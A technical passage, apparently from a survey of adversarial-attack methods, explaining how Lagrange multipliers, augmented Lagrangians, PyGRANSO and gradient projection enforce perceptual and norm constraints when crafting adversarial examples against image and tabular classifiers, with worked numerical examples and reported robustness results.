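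### Why a fixed weight is hard to choose

The simplest approach is to minimise a weighted sum,

$$-L(x+\delta,y)+w\,c(\delta),$$

where the constraint is $c(\delta)\le 0$ and $w\ge 0$ is a fixed weight. Suppose the perturbation is a single number, the loss is $4\delta-\delta^2$ and the limit is $\delta\le 1$, so $c(\delta)=\delta-1$. Without the constraint, the loss is highest at $\delta=2$. With it, the weighted sum is lowest at $\delta=(4-w)/2$.

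| Weight $w$ | Final $\delta$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | twice the limit |
| 1 | 1.5 | over the limit |
| 2 | 1.0 | exactly at the limit |
| 3 | 0.5 | half the budget unused |
| 4 | 0.0 | the attack never leaves the original input |

The right weight is 2 because the loss has slope 2 at the limit. The attacker doesn't know this slope in advance, and it can change during a run. If changes to other pixels triple the loss, the slope at the limit becomes 6, and a weight of 2 lets $\delta$ grow to 1.67.

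Some attacks penalise only violations, replacing $c$ with $\max(c,0)$. Any weight above 2 then puts the optimum exactly at the limit, but the gradient jumps there. With a weight of 40 and a step size of 0.025, one step takes an attack from 1.02 to about 0.07, and it has to climb again.

A common remedy is to repeat the attack with different weights. In *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, Hameed and György (2021) put the weight on the attack loss, start at 0.001 and multiply by ten until the attack succeeds. They then bisect between the largest weight that failed and the smallest that worked. They try nine weights for 1,000 iterations each, which makes 9,000 iterations per image. The search has to cover a wide range because, as Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) note from earlier work in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, the best weight varies by orders of magnitude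 between inputs and models. Each weight also stays fixed for a whole run, even if the right weight changes during the run.

### Adjusting the weight during the run

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is a weight that the attack adjusts as it goes. Each iteration has two steps:

1. **Perturbation:** the attack holds $\lambda$ fixed and takes a gradient descent step on $-L+\lambda c$.
2. **Multiplier:** the attack sets $\lambda$ to $\max(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,c(\delta))$, where $\eta$ is a second step size.

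While the perturbation breaks the limit, $c$ is positive and the multiplier rises, so the constraint pulls harder. When there is room to spare, the multiplier falls, but never below zero. In the one-dimensional example, with both values starting at zero, $\alpha=0.25$ and $\eta=1$, the run goes as follows:

| Iteration | $\delta$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
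| 3 | 1.63 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 2.01 |
| 7 | 1.04 | 2.22 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 2.12 |
| 12 | 0.97 | 1.99 |

The values settle at $\delta=1$ and $\lambda=2$, the weight that the attacker would otherwise have to guess. But the perturbation exceeds the limit from iteration 2 to iteration 7, and an attack that stopped at iteration 5 would return a perturbation 35% too large.

The multiplier step here uses the new perturbation. An attack can also update the perturbation and the multipliers simultaneously from their old values, but *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) notes that alternating updates, as used here, have stronger convergence guarantees when the Lagrangian (the multiplier-weighted sum) is strongly convex. Alternating updates require no more computation.

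### Splitting one SSIM limit into four inequalities

With several constraints, each has its own multiplier. Hameed and György used this to limit SSIM. For an original image $x$ and a perturbed image $z=x+\delta$, they write SSIM as a product $S_1S_2$, with

$$S_1=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_z+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_z^2+C_1},\qquad S_2=\frac{2\operatorname{cov}_{xz}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_z^2+C_2}.$$

Here $\mu$ is an image's mean pixel value, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its pixel values, $\operatorname{cov}_{xz}$ is the covariance between the two images, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. $S_1$ compares brightness, and $S_2$ compares contrast and structure.

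The product is hard to optimise, but each factor is easier to handle: within a suitable region, the images for which it exceeds a threshold form a convex set. Hameed and György therefore replace the single limit with four inequalities:

- **Brightness:** $S_1\ge\zeta_1$.
- **Contrast and structure:** $S_2\ge\zeta_2$.
- **Region for $S_1$:** $2\mu_x\mu_z\ge -C_1$. This always holds, because valid images cannot have negative means.
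- **Region for $S_2$:** $2\langle x-\mu_x,\,z-\mu_z\rangle\ge -C_2$. This excludes images in which light and dark areas have largely swapped places.

Separate limits on the two factors are stricter than a limit on their product. Thresholds of 0.99 for both factors guarantee an SSIM of at least 0.98, but an image with $S_1=1$ and $S_2=0.985$ fails the second threshold even though its SSIM is 0.985.

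In each iteration, the attack takes a gradient step on the perturbation, clips the image to the pixel range and updates the multipliers. The attack loss is zero while the model misclassifies the image, so only the constraint terms contribute to the gradient. They move the image back towards the original until it meets the thresholds or the model classifies it correctly again.

On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with both thresholds at 0.99, the attack fooled three defended classifiers every time, counting misclassification alone. On the classifier that had best resisted PGD, 0.65% of the successful images had an SSIM below 0.7, far below what the thresholds require, so the multipliers had not enforced the limit on every image. The share was still smaller than the 4.5% for the elastic-net attack, which penalises the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation. When Hameed and György counted only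 images with an SSIM of at least 0.9, their attack's success rate on this classifier was about 20 percentage points higher than the elastic-net attack's.

### What a quadratic term adds

An augmented Lagrangian combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty. In a standard form, the attack minimises

$$-L(x+\delta,y)+\frac{1}{2\rho}\Big(\max\{0,\;\lambda+\rho\,c(\delta)\}^2-\lambda^2\Big),$$

where $\rho>0$ is the penalty weight. While $\lambda+\rho c$ is positive, this equals $-L+\lambda c+\tfrac{\rho}{2}c^2$. After each minimisation, the attack sets $\lambda$ to $\max(0,\lambda+\rho c)$.

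The multiplier makes a moderate penalty weight sufficient. In the one-dimensional example with $\rho=8$, starting from $\lambda=0$, four rounds give $\delta=1.2$, 1.04, 1.008 and 1.0016, so each round cuts the violation to a fifth of its previous value. A quadratic penalty of the same weight without the multiplier stays at 1.2. It would need a weight of 1,248 to reach 1.0016, and gradient descent beyond the limit would then be stable only for step sizes below 0.0016, compared with 0.2 for a weight of 8.

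The quadratic term in turn corrects a weakness of the multiplier. Suppose the loss is $\delta^2$, with the same limit of 1. Its slope at the limit is again 2, but with $\lambda=2$ the sum $-\delta^2+2(\delta-1)$ has a maximum there, so any small error moves the attack away from the limit. Adding $2(\delta-1)^2$, the quadratic term for $\rho=4$, turns the maximum into a minimum. Neural-network losses can curve in either direction, so an attack may meet both cases. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) gives this added curvature as one benefit of the quadratic term. Another is that it steers the search towards feasible points while the multipliers are still inaccurate.

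The constraint's total weight in the gradient is $\lambda+\rho c$. The term $\lambda$ accumulates past violations, and $\rho c$ responds to the current one. Proportional-integral (PI) controllers use the same combination, which is why the title of *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* mentions PI control.

### ALMA and attacks on tabular data

ALMA, the attack by Rony and colleagues, uses an augmented Lagrangian to minimize the size of the perturbation, with a multiplier on the misclassification constraint. The constraint function is the true class's score minus the highest other score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Because of this division, multiplying all the scores by a positive constant does not change its value.

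The textbook method runs each minimisation almost to convergence before updating the multiplier, which is too slow for an attack of a few hundred iterations. ALMA instead updates the perturbation and the multiplier together at every iteration. On its own, this change made the multiplier spike, so Rony and colleagues smooth it. In runs of 1,000 iterations, each new value is 90% the old multiplier and 10% the newly computed one. In a test on one handwritten digit from the MNIST data set, smoothing reduced the $\ell_2$ norm of the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. Every ten iterations, ALMA also raises the penalty parameter $\rho$ by 20% if it has found no adversarial example yet and the constraint has improved by less than 5%. Once it finds an adversarial example, it starts to reduce the step size.

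They compared ALMA with the attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches over fixed weights, and adapted that attack to two perceptual distances, LPIPS and CIEDE2000 (a formula for how different two colours look). The table gives median distances, averaged over three models per data set. Lower is better. ALMA used 1,000 iterations, while the weight search used about 5,000 to 8,000 passes through the model.

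| Distance | Data set | ALMA | Weight search |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | CIFAR-10 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| $\ell_2$ | ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| CIEDE2000 | CIFAR-10 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| CIEDE2000 | ImageNet | 0.63 | 1.39 |
| LPIPS | CIFAR-10 | 0.0060 | 0.0047 |
| LPIPS | ImageNet | 0.0113 | 0.0207 |

The attacks also differ in their loss and optimiser, so the multiplier may not account for the whole difference. On one defended MNIST model, ALMA fooled the model on every image, while the weight search fooled it on only 2.6%. Running the weight search for ten times as many iterations made no real difference.

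ALMA was weaker under the $\ell_1$ norm. On ImageNet its median perturbation norm was 12.10, compared with 7.58 for an attack designed for p-norms, though ALMA succeeded on every image and the other attack on only 94%. Such comparisons also depend on correct code. Rony and colleagues found that an earlier CIEDE2000 attack computed wrong distances and gradients, and *AttackBench* reports critical errors in attack libraries that keep some attacks from running properly.

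Nishad and colleagues extend the method to data such as loan applications and network traffic, where rules relate the features to one another. Their attack, CAP, gives each rule its own multiplier and penalty weight. At regular intervals, it multiplies the penalty weights of the broken rules by a constant factor. A cap on the weights, for example 10,000, keeps any one term from overwhelming the rest.

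CAP was tested on five data sets with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.4, and an attack counted as successful only if the model made an error and every rule held. With 300 iterations, CAP succeeded on 83.8% of network-traffic examples, compared with 2.2% for PGD, which does not account for the rules, and 63.4% for MoEvA2, an evolutionary search that does. When CAP and MoEvA2 both had 625 iterations and MoEvA2 had a much larger population of candidates, MoEvA2 did better on loan applications, with 69.4% against 56.6%, and the two were within about a percentage point of each other on the other data sets. But each MoEvA2 iteration then took about 2 seconds on the loan data, compared with 0.33 seconds for CAP.

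### PyGRANSO and constraint-folding

PyGRANSO is a general solver for constrained problems that checks the quality of its solution to decide when to stop. It accepts any objective and constraints that are differentiable almost everywhere, including functions with kinks. Liang and colleagues adapted it to adversarial attacks. One iteration works as follows:

1. **Direction:** PyGRANSO replaces each constraint with a linear approximation and solves a quadratic problem for a direction that lowers a weighted sum of the objective and the total violation. If the direction would not reduce the violation enough, it lowers the weight of the objective and tries again.
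2. **Line search:** it tries different step lengths along this direction until the weighted sum falls sufficiently.
3. **Curvature:** it updates its estimate of the curvature from the change in the gradient.
4. **Stopping test:** it stops if the total violation and a stationarity measure are both below their tolerances, which Liang and colleagues set at 0.01.

The stationarity measure shows how close the gradients of the objective and the constraints come to cancelling. In the one-dimensional example, the slopes of 2 cancel at the limit. When the optimum is at a kink, a single gradient may not shrink near it, so PyGRANSO combines gradients from several recent points.

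The quadratic problem becomes harder as constraints are added, and the pixel range of a CIFAR-10 image alone amounts to 6,144 inequalities, two per value. Constraint-folding merges them into one:

$$\big\|\max\{(-x',\;x'-1),\,0\}\big\|_2\le 0,$$

where $x'$ is the perturbed image and the maximum applies to each entry. For pixel values of 1.03, −0.04 and 0.50, the violations are 0.03, 0.04 and 0, and the folded value is 0.05. It is zero only if every pixel is valid, so folding leaves the feasible set unchanged. The merged function has a kink at the edge of that set, which PyGRANSO can handle.

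Folding also helps with the $\ell_\infty$ limit. The gradient of the $\ell_\infty$ norm involves only the largest entries, so the solver would correct just a few pixels at a time. Liang and colleagues instead write the limit as separate bounds on each pixel and fold those into one constraint.

They also cap the loss, because an attack could otherwise keep raising it without satisfying the constraints. For ten classes, the cap on cross-entropy is $\ln 10\approx 2.3$. Above that value, the true class has a probability below one tenth, so another class must score higher. To avoid poor local optima, they make short runs from ten random starting points. They then continue from the feasible result with the best objective or, if none is feasible, from the result with the smallest constraint violation.

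### Results under standard and other distances

Liang and colleagues compared this method with APGD on defended models, using both cross-entropy and the margin loss. The figures are robust accuracies (%). ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Data set and budget | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, margin | PyGRANSO, cross-entropy | PyGRANSO, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_1$, 12 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 17.93 | 0.01 |
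| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 81.81 | 81.06 | 81.99 | 81.02 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 0.03 | 69.44 | 67.71 | 88.71 | 68.20 |
| ImageNet-100, $\ell_2$, 4.7 | 42.44 | 44.06 | 42.50 | 43.52 |
| ImageNet-100, $\ell_\infty$, 0.016 | 46.78 | 47.54 | 73.92 | 47.72 |

With the margin loss, the two attacks differ by at most about half a percentage point. With cross-entropy under $\ell_\infty$, PyGRANSO barely lowers the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from the 90.81% it has without any attack. Liang and colleagues suspect that the gradient of cross-entropy grows during the attack until it outweighs the constraints, whereas the margin loss keeps a constant scale.

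They also argue that evaluators should combine different solvers, but for these norms, adding PyGRANSO's adversarial examples to APGD's lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points. In the minimum-size problem, PyGRANSO found smaller $\ell_1$ perturbations than the fast adaptive boundary attack, with a mean of 12.02 against 13.92 on 88 CIFAR-10 images. The two methods' results were nearly equal under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$.

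PyGRANSO's main advantage is that it can handle other distances. Liang and colleagues knew of no attack to compare it with for the $\ell_{1.5}$ and $\ell_8$ norms, so they checked it against its own results. They found the smallest perturbation for each of 60 images, then solved the maximum-loss problem with budgets of 0.8 and 1.2 times that size. A perfect solver would give a robust accuracy of 100% at the smaller budget and 0% at the larger. The results were 98.3% and 13% for $\ell_{1.5}$, and 93.3% and 1% for $\ell_8$. The search clearly failed on the 13%, because the first run had already found adversarial examples for those images within the larger budget.

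For LPIPS with a budget of 0.5, the method with the margin loss fooled the model on every ImageNet-100 validation image without exceeding the budget, while the Lagrangian perceptual attack, a penalty method, reached 97.0%. The budget was generous, since much smaller perturbations were enough on the 85 images for which Liang and colleagues also solved the minimum-size problem.

PyGRANSO can take about ten times as long as APGD on the maximum-loss problem. On the minimum-size problem, it was faster on average than the fast adaptive boundary attack, except under $\ell_\infty$ on CIFAR-10. Liang and colleagues recommend it for evaluations where reliability matters more than speed, but not for adversarial training, which runs an attack on every batch of images.

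### Whether the constraints hold at the end of a run

Unlike exact projection, penalties and multipliers can produce infeasible iterates. The guarantees of an attack that uses them therefore depend on which point it returns and what it checks before returning it.

| Method | What it returns | What is certain |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM attack | the most similar image from its search over weights | the pixel range holds, but the SSIM limit may not |
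| ALMA | the smallest perturbation found that fools the model | the model errs and the pixel range holds, but the size has no upper limit |
| CAP, for one perturbation shared by many inputs | the iterate with the highest success rate on the training inputs | nothing for an individual input, where a rule may still be broken |
| PyGRANSO | a solution with its violation and stationarity values | the violation is within tolerance if the stopping test was met |

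*Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that its Lagrangian method converges to a locally optimal solution while enforcing the constraints. The paper studies people who change their own data to get a favourable decision from a classifier, and looks for the change that takes the least effort. But convergence guarantees little about a run that stops early, and Hameed and György say that their own algorithm may fail to solve the constrained problem. Failures can be frequent. In the LPIPS test, a faster version of the Lagrangian perceptual attack exceeded the limit on 41.6% of images even with the margin loss.

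PyGRANSO's tolerance also allows some constraint violation. A total violation of 0.01 would let one pixel value exceed an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03 by a third, although spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image it is only about 0.0002 per value. An evaluator can avoid relying on any of these guarantees by checking every constraint at each iterate and keeping the most damaging perturbation that satisfies them all.

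## Removing from the gradient the part that would break a constraint

A multiplier method needs many iterations to find the right weight for a constraint, while gradient projection computes a weight at every step from the gradients of the loss and the constraint. The resulting step leaves the constraint's value unchanged to first order, so halving the step size quarters the remaining change.

### Deriving the projected step

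Let $a$ be the gradient of the loss that the attack lowers, such as the loss for the chosen label in a targeted attack. Let $b$ be the gradient of a constraint function $c(\delta)$ that has reached its limit. A small step $u$ changes the constraint by about $\langle b,u\rangle$, so any direction $d$ with $\langle b,d\rangle=0$ is safe to first order. Gradient projection takes the safe direction nearest to $a$:

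$$\min_d\;\tfrac12\|d-a\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle b,d\rangle=0 .$$

The solution has the form $d=a+\mu b$, and the condition $\langle b,d\rangle=0$ determines $\mu$:

$$\mu=-\frac{\langle a,b\rangle}{\langle b,b\rangle}.$$

With this value, $a+\mu b$ is the projected gradient defined earlier. It is also the gradient of the loss plus $\mu$ times the constraint function, so $\mu$ acts as a penalty weight. In the one-dimensional example of the previous section, the formula gives $\mu=2$ at the limit, which the multiplier took about twelve iterations to reach. The attacker doesn't have to scale the constraint either, because multiplying $c$ by ten makes $b$ ten times longer and $\mu$ ten times smaller, which leaves $d$ the same.

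Take $a=(1,3)$ and $b=(1,-2)$. Then $\langle a,b\rangle=-5$ and $\langle b,b\rangle=5$, so $\mu=1$ and $d=(2,1)$. The attack descends, so a step of size $s$ adds $-sa$ or $-sd$ to the perturbation:

| Step | Change in loss | Change in constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient, $-s(1,3)$ | $-10s$ | $+5s$ |
| Projected gradient, $-s(2,1)$ | $-5s$ | $0$ |

The projected step gives up half of the progress on the loss. In general, the share it keeps is

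$$\frac{\langle a,d\rangle}{\langle a,a\rangle}=1-\frac{\langle a,b\rangle^2}{\langle a,a\rangle\langle b,b\rangle}=\sin^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $b$, here 135 degrees. If the two gradients are at right angles, the projection costs nothing. If they point in exactly opposite directions, nothing remains of the step.

### Taking the sign after the projection

Attacks under the $\ell_\infty$ norm usually step along the sign of the gradient, which undoes the projection. The sign of $d=(2,1)$ is $(1,1)$, and a step of $-s(1,1)$ lowers the loss by $4s$ but raises the constraint by $s$. The sign of the original gradient $(1,3)$ is also $(1,1)$, so the projection did not change the step.

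A simple remedy is to rescale $d$ so that its largest entry equals the step size. In the example, this gives $-s(1,\,0.5)$, which lowers the loss by $2.5s$ and leaves the constraint's value unchanged. But on a real image, a few large entries can set the scale, so most pixels barely change.

The best step under a per-pixel limit solves a linear program, which maximises $\langle a,u\rangle$ subject to $\langle b,u\rangle=0$ and $|u_i|\le1$, and the attacker then moves by $-su$. Its solution has the form

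$$u_i=\operatorname{sign}(a_i+\nu b_i),$$

with one number $\nu$ for all pixels. A one-dimensional search finds the $\nu$ at which $\langle b,u\rangle$ crosses zero. At that value, some entry of $a+\nu b$ is usually zero, and the matching entry of $u$ takes whatever value between −1 and 1 makes the sum exact. In the example, $\nu$ is 1.5 and $u$ is $(1,\,0.5)$. The weight differs from the $\mu=1$ of the ordinary projection because the attacker now measures the length of the step differently.

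### Clipping after the projection

Clipping can break the constraint as well. If the first pixel is already at its lower limit, the projected step $-s(2,1)$ would push it below that limit, so clipping changes the step to $-s(0,1)$. The constraint value then rises by $2s$, because the first pixel no longer changes to offset the effect of the second.

Bryniarski and colleagues alter the gradient, then project each step back into the size budget. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Defense*, clip each pixel change after a similar projection. With either method, the final step may therefore not be orthogonal to the constraint gradient once some pixels have reached their limits.

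The attacker can avoid the problem by fixing the values of those pixels before the projection. For example, suppose three pixels have $a=(1,3,2)$ and $b=(1,-2,1)$, with the first again at its lower limit.

- **Projecting, then clipping:** the projection gives $d=(1.5,\,2,\,2.5)$. Clipping leaves $-s(0,\,2,\,2.5)$, which raises the constraint by $1.5s$.
- **Fixing the pixel, then projecting:** the remaining entries are $(3,2)$ and $(-2,1)$, and the projection gives $(1.4,\,2.8)$. The step $-s(0,\,1.4,\,2.8)$ leaves the constraint unchanged and lowers the loss by $9.8s$.

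López and Dorronsoro (2009), in *Rosen's Projection Method for SVM Training*, derive a formula with this structure for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Each variable in their training problem has a lower and an upper limit, and one linear equation links all the variables. Their projected direction is zero for every variable at a limit, and for the rest it leaves out the component that would break the equation. In an attack, the projected direction may push another pixel past a limit it has already reached, even if the original gradient would not. The attacker then holds that pixel constant too and projects again.

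### Curved constraints and the correction step

Even without a sign or a clip, the projected step is safe only to first order. For a smooth constraint with matrix of second derivatives $H$,

$$c(\delta+u)\approx c(\delta)+\langle b,u\rangle+\tfrac12\,u^{\mathsf T}Hu .$$

The projection makes the middle term zero but leaves the last one. The perturbation therefore leaves the feasible set if the constraint function curves upwards along the step, and ends up inside the set if it curves downwards.

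Suppose an attack must keep the perturbation on the unit circle, where $c(\delta)=\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2-1$ equals zero, while increasing $\delta_1+\delta_2$. At $(1,0)$ the constraint gradient is $(2,0)$, so we remove the horizontal component of the objective's gradient $(1,1)$, which leaves $(0,1)$. A step of 0.1 in that direction leads to $(1,\,0.1)$, where $c=0.01$ and the distance from the centre is about 1.005.

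One correction step brings the point most of the way back. Newton's method linearises the constraint at the new point $z$ and moves along the constraint gradient to where the linear version is zero:

$$z'=z-\frac{c(z)}{\|\nabla c(z)\|_2^2}\,\nabla c(z).$$

The gradient $\nabla c(z)=(2,\,0.2)$ has squared length 4.04, so the attacker subtracts about $0.00248$ times this vector, giving $(0.99505,\,0.09950)$. At this point $c$ is about $0.000025$, roughly 400 times smaller than before. The tangent step had raised $\delta_1+\delta_2$ from 1 to 1.1, and the correction undoes about 0.005 of that gain. Short steps still make progress because the loss is proportional to the square of the step length and the gain to the step length itself.

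Without correction, the errors accumulate. Each tangent step of length 0.1 is at right angles to the current radius, so it adds exactly 0.01 to the squared distance from the centre. After 100 steps the squared distance has grown from 1 to 2, and the perturbation is 41% too long.

A correction after each step costs one more evaluation of the constraint and its gradient, which for a neural network means an extra forward and backward pass. The attacker can save this cost by folding the correction into the next step:

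$$u=-s\,d-\frac{c(\delta)}{\langle b,b\rangle}\,b .$$

This step repairs the violation left by the previous one while also making progress on the loss. It satisfies $c(\delta)+\langle b,u\rangle=0$, the condition that Pattipati (2009) gives for sequential quadratic programming in *Lecture 12*. PyGRANSO's direction step is closely related to this family of methods.

Tanabe (1974), in *An Algorithm for the Constrained Maximization in Nonlinear Programming*, analyses the limit of infinitely short steps, where the search becomes a continuous path that satisfies every constraint exactly and along which the objective never gets worse. A computer has to take finite steps, so the algorithm checks the constraints after each one. If any constraint is violated, it either retries with a shorter step or corrects the point. The correction reduces the sum of the squared constraint values while holding the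 objective at its current level. This is also a gradient projection, with the roles of the objective and the constraints swapped.

One of Tanabe's tests uses the ring between two circles of radius 2 and 4 around the origin as the feasible set. The goal is to get as close as possible to $(-1,0)$, which lies in the hole. The ring is not convex, so the guarantees for alternating projections do not apply. Starting from $(3,\,2.5)$, the algorithm followed the edge of the hole to the best point, $(-2,0)$, and was within about 0.005 of it by the 28th point in the sequence.

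### Several constraints at once

With $k$ active constraints, let $G$ be the matrix whose rows are their gradients. The attacker looks for the vector nearest to $a$ that is orthogonal to every row. It again has the form $d=a+G^{\mathsf T}\mu$, now with one multiplier per constraint, and the condition $Gd=0$ gives

$$\mu=-(GG^{\mathsf T})^{-1}Ga,\qquad d=Pa,\qquad P=I-G^{\mathsf T}(GG^{\mathsf T})^{-1}G .$$

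J. B. Rosen published the method based on this matrix in 1960. The attacker does not need to store $P$, which would have over nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image, and can instead solve a system of $k$ equations for $\mu$.

It might seem simpler to remove the components one after another, but this gives a different result unless the constraint gradients are orthogonal to each other. Let

$$b_1=(1,0,0),\qquad b_2=(1,1,0),\qquad a=(1,1,1).$$

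Only the third axis is orthogonal to both constraint gradients, so the joint projection is $(0,0,1)$. Removing the $b_1$ component first gives $(0,1,1)$, and then removing the $b_2$ component gives $(-0.5,\,0.5,\,1)$, which is orthogonal to $b_2$ but no longer to $b_1$. The opposite order happens to give the right answer here because the part of $a$ to be removed, $(1,1,0)$, is $b_2$ itself.

Repeating the cycle solves the problem. A second round gives $(-0.25,\,0.25,\,1)$, and each further round halves the error, so ten rounds reduce it to about 0.001. Tanabe proves that such cycles always converge to the joint projection, even if some constraint gradients depend linearly on others and $GG^{\mathsf T}$ has no inverse. Alternating projections converged to the wrong point in the earlier $\ell_2$ example, but that cannot happen here because every set is a plane through the origin. Convergence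 can be slow, though, and with two constraint gradients 10 degrees apart, reducing the error tenfold takes about 75 rounds.

Another remedy is to make the constraint gradients orthogonal first. Removing the component of $b_2$ along $b_1$ leaves $(0,1,0)$. Removing the components of $a$ along $b_1$ and this new vector then gives $(0,0,1)$ in one pass. A QR decomposition does the same for any number of constraints, and Pattipati recommends it for numerical stability.

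### Deciding which constraints are active

A constraint with room to spare should not restrict the step, so $G$ contains only the active ones. Rosen's method updates this set as it goes. For linear constraints, López and Dorronsoro and Pattipati describe essentially the following procedure:

1. **Direction:** compute $-Pa$ from the active constraints.
2. **Step length:** for each inactive constraint that the direction approaches, compute the distance to its limit. The smallest of these distances is the longest permitted step. Search for the best step up to that length.
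3. **Adding:** if the step reaches the maximum length, add the constraint that stopped it to the active set.
4. **Dropping:** if the direction is zero, look at the multipliers. If none is negative, stop. Otherwise, drop the constraint with the most negative multiplier and compute a new direction.

A zero direction can mean two different things, and the multipliers distinguish them. Return to $a=(1,3)$ and $b=(1,-2)$ with the first pixel at its lower limit. Writing that limit as $-\delta_1-x_1\le0$ gives it the gradient $(-1,0)$. Two independent constraints leave no free direction in two dimensions, so $d=0$. The multipliers satisfy

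$$(1,3)+2.5\,(-1,0)+1.5\,(1,-2)=(0,0).$$

Both multipliers are positive, so no small permitted step lowers the loss to first order, and the attack has reached a candidate solution. If the first pixel is at its upper limit instead, the gradient of that limit is $(1,0)$ and its multiplier is $-2.5$. The attack should drop this limit and can then take the step $-s(2,1)$, which moves the pixel back into its range.

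According to *Discussion on the convergence of Rosen's gradient projection method* (1987), which proves convergence in three dimensions, a rigorous proof for this method had been an open question since 1960. *Global convergence of Rosen's gradient projection method* (1989) resolves the problem completely, according to its abstract. These results don't apply to an attack that takes fixed steps along curved constraints, because it doesn't follow the procedure above.

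The procedure also handles pixel limits slowly. According to NEOS Guide's *Gradient Projection Methods*, classical active-set methods add or drop at most one constraint per iteration. If an $\ell_\infty$ attack starts from a zero perturbation, with no pixel at a limit, and ends with 3,000 pixels at their limits, such a method needs at least 3,000 iterations. PGD can clip all 3,000 pixels in one iteration. For images, it makes sense to fix in one step all the pixels that would leave their range, and to use the matrix only for the few constraints that link pixels.

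Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, apply Rosen's matrix to adversarial attacks, again in the limit of infinitely short steps. Inside the ball, the perturbation follows the loss gradient. On the surface of an $\ell_2$ ball, it follows the part of the gradient along the surface, and it stops when the gradient points straight outwards or inwards. Under $\ell_\infty$, the projection zeroes the gradient for every pixel that has used its full budget. They show that the loss never falls along this path, since $\langle a,Pa\rangle=\|Pa\|_2^2$ cannot be negative. Their formula, as written, has no rule for dropping a constraint, so it holds a pixel at its limit even if the gradient later points back inside, while PGD lets the pixel return.

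### Projecting only when the gradients conflict

For a single constraint, $\mu$ is negative exactly when $\langle a,b\rangle$ is positive. The full gradient step then lowers both the loss and the constraint, so projection is useful only when $\langle a,b\rangle$ is negative. With $a=(1,3)$ and $b=(1,2)$, for example, the full step lowers the loss by $10s$ and the constraint by $7s$. The projected gradient is $(-0.4,\,0.2)$, and a step against it lowers the loss by only $0.2s$.

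Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, use the same condition to train one network on several tasks. The gradients there are with respect to the network's weights, and each task has its own loss. Their method, PCGrad, works as follows:

1. For each task, start with its gradient and go through the other tasks in random order.
2. If the current vector has a negative inner product with another task's original gradient, remove the component along that gradient. Otherwise, leave the vector as it is.
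3. Add up the resulting vectors and take a step with the sum.

For two tasks with gradients $(1,3)$ and $(1,-2)$, the projected vectors are $(2,1)$ and $(1.5,\,-0.5)$, and their sum is $(3.5,\,0.5)$. A descent step of size $s$ along this sum lowers the first loss by $5s$ and the second by $2.5s$. Projecting both gradients suits multi-task learning, where both losses should keep falling. An attacker who only needs a constraint to hold gains nothing by pushing the constrained quantity further below its limit, so projecting the loss gradient alone is usually enough.

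Yu and colleagues expect trouble when the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the loss curves sharply. The longer gradient then dominates the step, and the linear approximation overestimates the gain on its task and underestimates the damage to the other. They don't regard conflict alone as harmful, since the ordinary average of the gradients still lowers the total loss. They prove that, under conditions like these and with a large enough step, one PCGrad update leaves the total loss no higher than a plain gradient step would.

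They also prove that, for two convex losses and a small enough step size, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the total loss or to a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. At such a point both projected vectors are zero, and training stalls. They consider this unlikely in practice because training on random samples of the data makes the gradients noisy. An attack on a single image usually has no such noise. If the constraint is at its limit, stopping there is correct, because no small permitted step lowers the loss to first order. If the constraint still has room, the attack has stopped too early. PCGrad's condition does not distinguish the two cases because it depends only on the gradients, not on the constraint's value. An attacker should therefore also check the value, and use the full gradient while there is room for the step.

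With several tasks, PCGrad removes components one after another, so it has the weakness described above. Suppose two constraints have the gradients $b_1=(1,0,0)$ and $b_2=(-1,1,0)$, and the attack gradient is $a=(0,-1,1)$, which conflicts only with $b_2$. If the attacker checks $b_1$ first and then $b_2$, the result is $(-0.5,\,-0.5,\,1)$, which conflicts with $b_1$. If the attacker checks $b_2$ first and then $b_1$, the result is $(0,\,-0.5,\,1)$, which conflicts with $b_2$ again. Neither order gives a safe direction in one pass, whereas the joint projection gives $(0,0,1)$.

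*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a competing method, makes the related criticism that PCGrad does not solve a clear optimisation problem at each step and has a convergence guarantee for only two tasks. Yu and colleagues do refer to further analysis for more tasks in their appendix. The 2021 paper also suggests that, because the random order matters, removing the conflicting part may not always be the right idea.

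For inequality constraints, the conflict condition does have an exact counterpart with a clear objective. The attacker chooses the multipliers by solving

$$\min_{\mu\ge0}\;\|a+G^{\mathsf T}\mu\|_2^2$$

and steps along $-(a+G^{\mathsf T}\mu)$. This is the direction nearest to $-a$ that raises none of the active constraints to first order. Constraints that need no weight get a multiplier of zero, which does the work of the dropping rule. With one constraint, the solution is to project if the gradients conflict and to leave $a$ alone otherwise. With a handful of constraints, the problem has only a handful of unknowns, so solving it costs little compared with a gradient through the model.

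### How much of the gradient remains

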